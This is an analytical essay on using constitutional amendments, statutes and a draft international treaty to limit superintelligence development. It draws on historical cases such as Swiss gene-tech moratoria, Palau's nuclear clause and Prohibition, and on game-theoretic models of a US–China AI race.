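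An older proposal, *H.J. Res. 54* in the U.S. House of Representatives, would affect AI companies more. It would reserve constitutional rights for natural persons and so deny them to corporations too. Under it, Character.AI could not have claimed free speech as a defense. The resolution went to the House Judiciary Committee. Move to Amend (2026), a group that campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, now opposes such rights for AI as well.

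An Alaska House committee considered adding a duty to regulate AI to a similar amendment about corporations. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from machine-written meeting summaries. The addition would have required the legislature to regulate AI systems to protect the rights of natural persons, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee debates denying personhood to AI in constitutional amendment* (2026). Nobody formally offered it when the committee approved the rest of the measure in April, according to Citizen Portal's *House Judiciary Committee Reports Three Measures, Adopts Amendments* (2026).

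New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment that, instead of limiting technology, would have given individuals a right to use computing resources. A committee voted 17 to 0 against it, and the House killed it in January 2026 (FastDemocracy, *relating to the right to compute*, 2025). One of its sponsors, Keith Ammon, then put the idea into an ordinary bill with exceptions for dangerous uses, and the House passed it by voice vote (Business NH Magazine, *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*). Legislators will apparently accept a rule in a statute that they won't accept in a constitution, at least when the statute has exceptions.

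### Greece and Chile

Greece has gone furthest toward putting AI in a national constitution. In May 2026, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis proposed a clause translated in the Associated Press article *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026) as "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society." Under the clause, risks should also be mitigated and the advantages fully realized.

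In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve any constitutional change, with an election between them. One must approve it by three-fifths, or 180 of 300 members, and the other by a majority. The AI clause received 161 votes in July 2026 and again in September, when 95 members voted against it and 37 voted "present" (Newsbeast's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*). It therefore needs 180 votes in the next parliament. Newsit's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) notes that the next government will have to win over at least one opposition party on every provision. The opposition withheld its votes from the whole package, which also covered private universities and the prosecution of ministers, so the vote is weak evidence of its views on AI.

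If Greece adopts the clause, it will not be able to revise its constitution again for five years. But the clause's wording is so general that a government could defend almost any AI policy under it, including building a superintelligence as fast as possible, by saying the policy serves the prosperity of society.

Courts do sometimes enforce vague clauses. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to say that scientific and technological development must serve people, and to protect brain activity and the data that comes from it. Two years later Chile's Supreme Court relied partly on that text when it ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-scanning headsets, to delete the data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one and had been a leading promoter of the amendment. A Greek court could use the AI clause in a similar way if somebody brought the right case. However, the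 Chilean ruling only required one foreign company to delete one customer's data, while a ruling against frontier development would place a far greater burden on companies that do their training elsewhere.

### Ohio's data center petition

The closest thing to a constitutional limit on building AI is an amendment that rural residents of southwest Ohio are petitioning for. It would ban new data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The residents are mostly worried about water, farmland and electricity.

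That would restrict AI development only slightly. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which was typical of the leading chips of 2022. A site just under the limit could hold about 18,000 chips. It would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in a little over five months, and a run of 10²⁷ in more than four years. Newer chips would take less time. A developer that wanted a larger site could also build it in another state, such as Indiana.

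Unlike the other amendments, Ohio's proposed data center ban has opponents with an economic stake in defeating it. WVXU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) predicts that business groups and trade unions will fight it. The article cites a study by the state Chamber of Commerce's research arm that credits data centers with more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue in 2024, of which only $260 million was a direct contribution. In the Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*, an electricians' union official says the projects have revived demand for his members' work.

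The organizers of a proposed Ohio amendment to ban big data centers missed the 2026 ballot and are aiming for 2027. They had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November, after about seven months, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). High turnout in the governor's race raised the requirement from about 413,000 valid signatures to more than 459,000. If the deadline is again July 1, they must collect at least 41,000 a month, about double their pace so far. Ohio voters approved 21 local restrictions or bans on data centers in November, so the cause is popular. If the amendment passes, voters could later remove it by a simple majority, which is all Ohio requires to amend its constitution.

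### Switzerland: five years that became twenty-five

Older technologies offer better evidence of what happens after a limit enters a constitution. Switzerland has put such limits in its constitution more than once, because 100,000 citizens there can force a vote on an amendment, which passes with a majority of both voters and cantons.

On November 27, 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters and every canton approved a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops and farm animals. The government and Parliament had opposed it. The moratorium allowed research, and farmers could still import some modified animal feed.

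The constitutional clause expired in November 2010. Parliament has kept the moratorium going by amending an ordinary statute, the Gene Technology Act, in 2010, 2012, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The current end date is December 31, 2030, so a five-year rule will have lasted 25 years. It had constitutional protection for only the first five, so entrenchment can't explain the other twenty. The moratorium would also have lapsed at each end date if Parliament had done nothing.

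A better explanation is that few people in Switzerland lost much from the moratorium. Many farmers wanted to market their products as free of genetic modification, and the main farmers' union supported the ban. Syngenta, a Basel company that was one of the world's largest sellers of modified seed, could still sell it abroad. In 2012 a national research program reported that modified crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment, but would bring Swiss farmers little profit. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. If the scientists were right, the country has kept a mistaken rule for a long time but lost little money by it.

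Swiss voters were less willing to adopt a limit that threatened a big local industry. In June 1998 they rejected, by about two to one, an amendment that would have banned genetically modified animals, patents on them and the release of modified crops. Drug companies, which used modified animals in research, campaigned hard against it. The comparison is rough because the two proposals differed in other ways and Europeans became more suspicious of modified food between the votes.

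Switzerland also put a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear power plants into its constitution in 1990, with 54.5 percent of the vote. It had little effect on the utilities, because nobody was about to build a plant. The moratorium expired in 2000, and in 2003, 58.4 percent of voters rejected a proposal for another. That proposal would also have made it harder to keep old reactors running, and the existing plants supplied nearly 40 percent of the country's electricity.

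### Austria: a ban that moved up

Austria built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, at a cost of more than 5 billion schillings, and then held a referendum on whether to switch it on. On November 5, 1978, 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted against him more than against the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute that December.

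This limit did have organized opponents. The publicly owned utilities had paid for the plant, and industry and the trade unions wanted to use it. A 1980 petition to repeal the ban collected more than 400,000 signatures. In March 1985, an attempt in Parliament to reopen the question failed to get the two-thirds majority that the parties had agreed to require, and the owners began to wind up the project. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended any serious prospect of a revival.

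Austria's parliament raised the country's ban on nuclear power to constitutional rank only in 1999, when it also prohibited nuclear weapons on Austrian soil. By then Austria had no nuclear industry left to object. Changing the ban now takes two-thirds of the votes in the lower house. The ban was still an ordinary statute during the difficult years from 1978 to 1986, and it has faced no comparable test since it became constitutional. Its backers could reasonably reply that such a test may still come, perhaps from a new type of reactor, and that the extra protection took almost no effort to add.

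### Palau: eight votes on one agreement

Palau, a Pacific island group of about 15,000 people, is the clearest example of an entrenched limit under pressure. The United States had governed it for the United Nations since the Second World War. The constitution Palauans approved in 1979 barred anyone from using, testing, storing or disposing of nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants and their waste unless 75 percent of the votes in a referendum on that specific question approved it.

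The United States wanted military access to Palau and would not confirm or deny whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. It offered Palau independence, defense and several hundred million dollars in a Compact of Free Association that would let ships in without that confirmation. Palau's constitution therefore required the Compact to win 75 percent of the votes in a referendum.

| Vote on the Compact | In favor | Outcome |
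|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62% | Below 75% |
| September 1984 | 67% | Below 75% |
| February 1986 | 72% | Below 75% |
| December 1986 | 66% | Below 75% |
| June 1987 | 68% | Below 75% |
| August 1987 | 73% | Courts overturned it in 1988 |
| February 1990 | 61% | Below 75% |
| November 1993 | 68% | Passed under a lower threshold |

After the February 1986 vote, President Lazarus Salii declared that 72 percent was enough to approve the Compact, because it did not allow the United States to store nuclear weapons in Palau. Palau's Supreme Court disagreed. In 1987 the government ran short of money and laid off about 900 employees, which added to the pressure for approval. That August, voters approved an amendment lowering the threshold to a simple majority, and then approved the Compact. A group of women sued to overturn the result, but withdrew the case after somebody shot dead the father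 of a lawyer on their side. They sued again in 1988 and won, because the government had not followed the procedure for amending the constitution.

The nuclear clause was vulnerable because amending the constitution was easier than satisfying the clause. An amendment to accommodate the Compact required only a majority of the votes overall and in three-quarters of Palau's 16 states. Voters validly approved such an amendment in November 1992, with about 62 percent in favor, and a year later 68 percent approved the Compact. Palau became independent on October 1, 1994.

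Palau had hardly any industry that would have profited from nuclear material, but its government needed the Compact's money and was under pressure from the far more powerful United States. The constitution's 75 percent rule withstood both for a decade. It also delayed independence, which a clear majority of voters had wanted since 1983, and contributed to the political violence of those years. Yet the nuclear clause is still in the constitution, and the lower threshold applied only to the Compact. The Compact itself bars the United States from storing nuclear weapons in Palau, though American ships may visit without disclosing whether they carry any.

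### New Zealand's ordinary law

New Zealand has no entrenched constitution, so its ban on nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships is an ordinary law. Parliament passed it in June 1987 by 39 votes to 29, making the country a nuclear-free zone. The next Parliament could have repealed it by a simple majority.

The United States had already suspended its defense obligations to New Zealand in 1986 because of its nuclear-free policy. Some politicians and officers wanted to restore the alliance, but no domestic industry depended on visits from nuclear ships, and the Americans did not restrict trade. The opposition National Party accepted the law before it won the 1990 election. In 2004 its leader, Don Brash, reportedly told visiting American senators that the ban would be "gone by lunchtime" if he won. He spent months denying it and lost the 2005 election, and his successors kept the law. In November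 2016 an American destroyer visited for the first time in more than thirty years, in compliance with the ban.

American pressure probably helped New Zealand's law survive, since repeal would have looked like giving in. The law was an ordinary statute, yet it outlasted Palau's 75 percent rule, which also faced American pressure. But New Zealand was richer and did not need American money to pay its civil servants.

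### When the losers are strong at home

The United States has put one product ban in its Constitution, the Eighteenth Amendment, which prohibited making, selling and transporting intoxicating liquor. The states ratified it in January 1919. Thirteen states could have blocked its repeal, and as late as 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write it, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The country repealed the amendment on December 5, 1933.

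Prohibition hurt brewers, distillers and millions of drinkers. It also deprived the Treasury of tax revenue that it badly wanted by the time of the Depression. Criminals who sold liquor gained a market, but they could hardly defend the law in public.

| Limit | Legal form | Main losers at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss moratorium on modified crops, 2005 | Constitution for 5 years, then statute | Few; seed companies sold abroad | In force until at least 2030 |
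| Swiss moratorium on nuclear plants, 1990 | Constitution for 10 years | Utilities, mildly | Lapsed in 2000 |
| Austrian nuclear ban, 1978 | Statute, then constitution from 1999 | Utilities and unions, until the 1980s | In force |
| Palau's nuclear clause, 1979 | Constitution, 75% to permit | Government short of money | Threshold lowered for the Compact in 1992 |
| New Zealand's nuclear-free law, 1987 | Statute | Supporters of the alliance | In force |
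| U.S. Prohibition, 1919 | Constitution | Brewers, distillers, drinkers, the Treasury | Repealed in 1933 |

Six hand-picked cases can't prove much, but in these, legal form was a poor predictor of whether a limit lasted. The limits that lasted either had no powerful domestic industry against them or, like Austria's, stayed in place until that industry lost interest in fighting them. A constitutional limit on frontier AI would be easiest to pass in countries such as Greece, which have no frontier developers. In the United States and China it would look more like Prohibition, though the public might miss superintelligence less than alcohol because people aren't already used to having it.

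### Words that change their meaning

Prohibition also shows how a constitutional limit can change without an amendment. The Eighteenth Amendment did not define "intoxicating," so Congress set the line at half a percent alcohol by ordinary law. In March 1933, months before repeal, it passed another law allowing beer of 3.2 percent, on the theory that such beer was not intoxicating.

In *The limits of generality for constitutional design* (2023), the economist Young argues that the meanings of constitutional clauses normally change over time. He criticizes Buchanan's wish to write a ban on discriminatory politics into the U.S. Constitution. Young thinks that every clause needs interpreting because language is never exact, and that meanings shift as technology and society change. People who would gain from a new reading will work to get it accepted, so a clause can eventually come to protect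 what it was written to prevent.

His main example is the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several states." In the early nineteenth century "commerce" meant roughly trade, and the Supreme Court used the clause mostly to stop states from obstructing it. By 1942, in *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court allowed Congress to limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. The clause's wording had not changed. A federal statute banning superintelligence would probably rest on this broader reading, so reinterpretation can help supporters of a limit as well as hurt them.

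Young accepts a theory, developed by Weingast among others, that a written constitution lets citizens and officials recognize the same violation at the same time and act together against it. This partly answers de Jasay's objection that nobody can enforce a constitution against the government. Such coordination works only if the text is clear enough for people to agree that somebody has broken it.

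He therefore suggests that clauses about procedure may do better than clauses about substance. Palau's experience supports this. President Salii's reading of the nuclear clause failed because the Compact won 72 percent of the vote and the clause required 75, and the Compact's supporters finally had to lower the threshold by amendment. Salii had attacked the one debatable part of the clause, whether letting ships pass through counted as using or storing weapons.

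The scope of a constitutional clause reading "no person shall build a superintelligence" would depend on who defines "superintelligence." A procedural clause might instead require a two-thirds vote of the legislature before anyone trains a model beyond a limit that an independent agency sets each year. The agency could keep the limit current, and everyone could see if the legislature had not voted. Opponents of the limit would then focus much of their effort on appointments to the agency.

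### How long constitutions last

A clause normally ends with its constitution unless the next one copies it. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2009), Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted 17 years on average. Half end by age 18, and about 19 percent reach 50.

If half of constitutions disappear within 18 years, the average risk is about 3.8 percent a year. At that constant rate only 15 percent would reach 50. More than that do, so the risk seems to fall somewhat after the early years. Western European constitutions lasted 32 years on average, and Latin American ones about 12. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), a book based on the same data, reports that constitutions last longer when more groups help to write them, when they are detailed, and when they are reasonably easy to amend. The last finding is a problem for anyone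 who wants a nearly unchangeable rule, since a constitution that can't adapt may be thrown out whole.

These averages are a poor guide to the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. The U.S. Constitution has been in force since 1789. China's current constitution, its fourth since 1949, dates from 1982, and the Communist Party has had no trouble amending it. The 1982 text limited presidents to two consecutive terms, but in March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit before it could bar Xi Jinping from a third term. A limit on AI in China's constitution would presumably last only as long as the party's leaders were willing to abide by it.

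### Binding people who had no vote

Thomas Jefferson raised the main democratic objection to durable constitutional rules in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, and he calculated from mortality tables that a majority of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time, and that enforcing one longer would be "an act of force, and not of right." Constitutions have typically lasted about that long.

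Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements and debts incurred for later generations' benefit, so the living owe something in return. He also worried that a government whose laws all expired regularly would lose public respect, and that property would become insecure as each expiry date approached. He thought people could be taken to consent to old laws that they did not bother to repeal. That argument works for ordinary statutes but is much weaker for entrenched ones, because a majority may well try to repeal them and fail.

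In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because people who write constitutions are usually binding others, such as their political rivals or their descendants. Everyone who voted on Austria's Zwentendorf reactor is now in their late sixties or older. Younger Austrians seem happy with the result, but if a bare majority wanted a reactor, they could not have one.

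The objection that a constitutional ban binds later generations applies to building superintelligence as well as to banning it. A generation that builds it may decide the future for everyone later, and far more firmly than a constitution could, since voters can eventually lift a ban. But a ban also does irreversible harm. People who die of a disease that a more capable AI would have helped cure do not benefit if a later generation lifts the ban. How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much good the technology would do, and people disagree about both.

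An expiry date answers much of the objection. Each new Parliament has had to decide whether to renew the Swiss moratorium, and so far each has. But a single distracted or well-lobbied Parliament could let it lapse.

### Commitments outside constitutions

The legal scholar Oren Perez thinks constitutional entrenchment is a poor tool for problems such as climate change and AI, because it uses up scarce political capital, later politicians can still undo it, it applies only within one country, and it may not suit risks that arise in software. He considers alternatives in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

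Climate laws are Perez's main example of a substitute. Britain and New Zealand each have a statute with long-term emissions targets, an independent commission that monitors the government, and a duty to report to Parliament. A government could abolish the commission by ordinary law, but Perez expects the public trust it has earned to make that politically difficult. In 2025, after he wrote, New Zealand's government moved to take away part of its commission's advisory role, and the leader of Britain's Conservatives promised to repeal the British act. But by then the British act had lasted 17 years, as long as the average constitution, under governments of both main parties.

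Perez also discusses private standards that companies sign up to across borders. These can bind a firm to more than the law requires, but they are only as strong as the bodies that run them. The voluntary AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 were not encouraging examples.

His more surprising suggestion is to build policies into physical infrastructure. A mayor who wants slower traffic can install speed bumps, which the next mayor would have to pay to dig up, whereas a lower speed limit can simply be raised again. In New York, Michael Bloomberg required schools to teach music, a rule that any successor could drop. The Australian city of Orange built a conservatorium, which is harder to undo.

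Perez argues that people should adopt any such device only if they have deliberated more carefully than usual, with future generations' interests in mind, and if it includes some way to release them from it later.

Austria's ban on nuclear power became harder to reverse, by accident, when the owners of the Zwentendorf plant gave up on it and began selling parts to German power stations. Opening the plant would then have taken new money as well as new votes. In AI, physical investment has so far mostly made limits harder to impose. Each new data center, like Anthropic's noncancelable cloud contracts, makes a pause more expensive for the companies, their lenders, and the towns that expect the tax revenue.

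## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A constitutional ban binds only the country that adopts it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States halted frontier development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries halted, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

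Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a full draft of a treaty to halt its development, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and any country could join. A commentary compares each article to older arms agreements. Scher and his co-authors admit that they are not experts in international law, that their numbers are guesses, and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

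### What the draft forbids

Each country would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is as hard to test for safely as the similar one in the Sanders–Casar bill. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count computing operations.

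| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The commentary describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the treaty text.

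The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and at about a thousandth of the computation used to train today's leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training it again would be illegal. People could still use existing models.

A cap on computing would not be enough by itself, because the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by about two-thirds each year as researchers find better methods. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2022) unmonitored. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. After four more years of such progress, that many operations could train a model that would take 4 × 10²⁵ today, about 13 times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

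The draft therefore restricts research too. Governments would stop or monitor work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on better AI chips, and on approaches to AI other than machine learning. Teaching or publishing banned research would also be illegal. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

The limits on research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and governments could keep track of where they work. They point out that since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But a great deal of AI research is already public, and millions of people know the basics. The commentary concedes that a few people developing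 a new approach on ordinary computers would be hard to catch.

### Counting the chips

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

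New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The chips might eventually have built-in ways to enforce some of these rules, but until then inspectors would need to be on site.

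The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much. METR's November 2026 finding about Anthropic showed that this had changed. A halt agreed now would also have to control what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive.

### Two vetoes

The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, which could later admit others. Both would have to agree to every decision, including amendments, and other countries would have no vote. The head of a technical body could change the computing limits at once if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it.

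As Buchanan and Tullock's framework predicts, a high threshold for change protects the default, which here is the ban. Neither country could relax the ban alone, but either could refuse to tighten the limits as training became more efficient, which would weaken the ban without an amendment.

The vetoes are more damaging to enforcement. A country that suspected a secret project could request a "challenge inspection," and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, though no country has ever requested one.

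If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would allow any member with credible evidence to take "protective actions" without a prior vote, including hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing data centers. The other members would agree not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression. The commentary cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither superpower seems likely to accept an attack on its own data centers because of a treaty clause.

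The exit clause has the same weakness. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, which is ordinary treaty language. But it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for this. The threat of attack might keep a small country in the treaty, but the United States and China would stay only if they thought it was in their interest, so the draft depends on a halt being self-enforcing between them.

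### Three obstacles

Steven Koonin is a physicist and former Energy Department official now at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on how people use AI within a country but objects, for three reasons, to treaties that would limit what anyone in the world may develop.

His first reason is that compliance is hard to verify. Making a nuclear weapon takes large plants that inspectors can visit and rare materials they can weigh. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinates its people against an obscure disease may reveal a weapons program. From outside, a data center training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin concludes that a determined developer needs only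 "a credit card and a cloud account."

That is true of small models but not of frontier ones. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years, so a developer needs a huge site that shows up in satellite images. But he is right that the images cannot show what the site is computing. Inspectors have to go inside, and governments resist that. Chatham House, a British think tank, judged in March 2026 that China could not accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training processes, and that the United States saw no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

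The second obstacle is self-interest. Koonin compares AI with climate change, where countries signed agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris and then missed their targets or withdrew. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on particular industries, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing. He expects the problem to be worse with AI because it also brings military power, and an authoritarian rival could cheat in private while a democracy complied openly.

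The climate comparison omits the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They had affordable substitutes, which fits Koonin's own rule that states comply when complying is cheap. Superintelligence also differs from carbon because a country bears only a small part of the damage from its own emissions, but would suffer along with everybody else if it lost control of a superintelligence.

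His third obstacle is the breadth of AI's benefits. A country that gave up better AI would give up new drugs, better harvests and faster economic growth, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons loses only one kind of weapon. Doctors, farmers and many others would therefore press their governments to leave the treaty. The draft would ease this pressure by letting people use current models and continue narrow research. A halt of two or three years might survive the pressure, but a halt of several decades seems less likely to.

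Koonin would instead keep the United States in the lead, make its developers disclose more to the government, and seek agreements on a few narrow dangers, such as using AI to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that a Hoover colleague, the historian Niall Ferguson, draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear age and wants a US–China détente built on AI arms control.

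### When mutual restraint is stable

Koonin doesn't use game theory, but his argument about self-interest implies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers a mutual halt to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race.

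One set of invented numbers can produce both games. Suppose a mutual pause is worth 0 to each country, winning the race is worth 10, and losing it is worth −10. A country racing alone wins unless it loses control of its system, which happens 10 percent of the time. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of losing control rises to 15 percent because they take fewer precautions. Losing control is worth −C to each country.

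If C is 20, a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The table lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| C = 20: prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
| US races | 7, −11 | −3, −3 |

Racing is better for the United States in both columns, and the same goes for China, so they both race and end up with −3. Now suppose C is 120, so that losing control is 12 times as bad as losing the race.

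| C = 120: trust dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0, 0 | −21, −3 |
| US races | −3, −21 | −18, −18 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too. If China races, racing is still the lesser evil.

The switch comes at C = 90, where a lone racer's expected loss from disaster equals its expected gain from winning. A smaller prize has the same effect. If C stays at 20 but the payoffs are only 2 for winning and −2 for losing, a lone racer expects −0.2 and the game is again a trust dilemma. So the disagreement is about how much winning is worth compared with how likely and how bad a loss of control would be. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control, or that the winner of the race would dominate the world, will see a prisoner's dilemma.

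The two games also need different amounts of verification. In the trust dilemma above, the United States should pause if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to pause. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is only one in nine, which is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless because each side wants to cheat even if it trusts the other to pause. Inspections help only if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to start racing too. With C at 20, they would have to catch it in time more than 70 percent of the time.

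People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman add that, if so, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants America to win the race. He seemed to assume that the country could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, which the paper says "could be a tall order." A larger expected advantage therefore also makes racing more dangerous, even if the technology stays under control.

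Fear of the other side can still defeat such a treaty. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad as the disaster. That government would go ahead, but if inspections lowered the chance of China building it to 5 percent, it would do better to hold back.

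Their case is weaker on whether inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They agree with Koonin that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems. They expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy. But in 2026, the companies closest to building one are selling their newest models to millions of customers, and the same data centers can support both that business and work on superintelligence.

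*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for differences in ability between the two countries. Its model covers the prisoner's dilemma, the trust dilemma, and a third case in which the leader pauses out of fear of disaster but the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, which suggests that the narrow gap between American and Chinese models is bad for a treaty. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, since a country that races might take the risks and gain nothing.

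Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are limited today but improving, because more people now believe that losing control would be catastrophic. Their evidence is mostly open letters, surveys of researchers and American opinion polls, but leaders in Washington and Beijing are the ones who would have to believe it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests those leaders still expect more gain than loss from racing.

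### How arms treaties have ended

| Treaty | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States left in order to build missile defenses |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States left, citing Russian violations |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | North Korea left in 2003; about 190 countries remain |
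| Landmine ban | Since 1999 | Five neighbors of Russia gave notice in 2025 |

The history of the INF Treaty largely fits the trust-dilemma view. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty five years later, after failing to change Russia's behavior. But American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same missiles. A halt that covered only two countries would face the same complaint about a third country.

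The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the landmine ban fit Koonin's view better. President Bush withdrew from the first, which Russia wanted to keep. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the second because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never signed it. These countries left because keeping the promise had become more dangerous, not because other members were cheating.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine, though it said it would stay within the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement ready.

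New START therefore lost its inspections years before it lost its limits, and a dispute over another issue caused much of the damage. A dispute over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, could damage an AI treaty in the same way. The draft has no end date, so it would at least avoid New START's expiry problem.

The three American–Russian treaties lasted 30, 31 and 15 years. A 15-year halt would give researchers a long time to work on controlling superintelligence, but its collapse could be more dangerous than New START's. When New START expired, both countries already had thousands of warheads and neither gained a sudden advantage. If an AI halt collapsed, the chips would still exist, and one country might build superintelligence in a year or two. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need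 a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the chips' other uses were worth the risk.

North Korea is the only country to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a weapon three years later despite threats and sanctions. One departure in more than fifty years is a good record for nuclear weapons, but it would not be good enough for superintelligence if a single one could be fatal.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

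The United States and China talked about AI in 2026. Axios reported in September that after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its own account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control."

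Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Biden's White House did put a narrower understanding with Xi in writing in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

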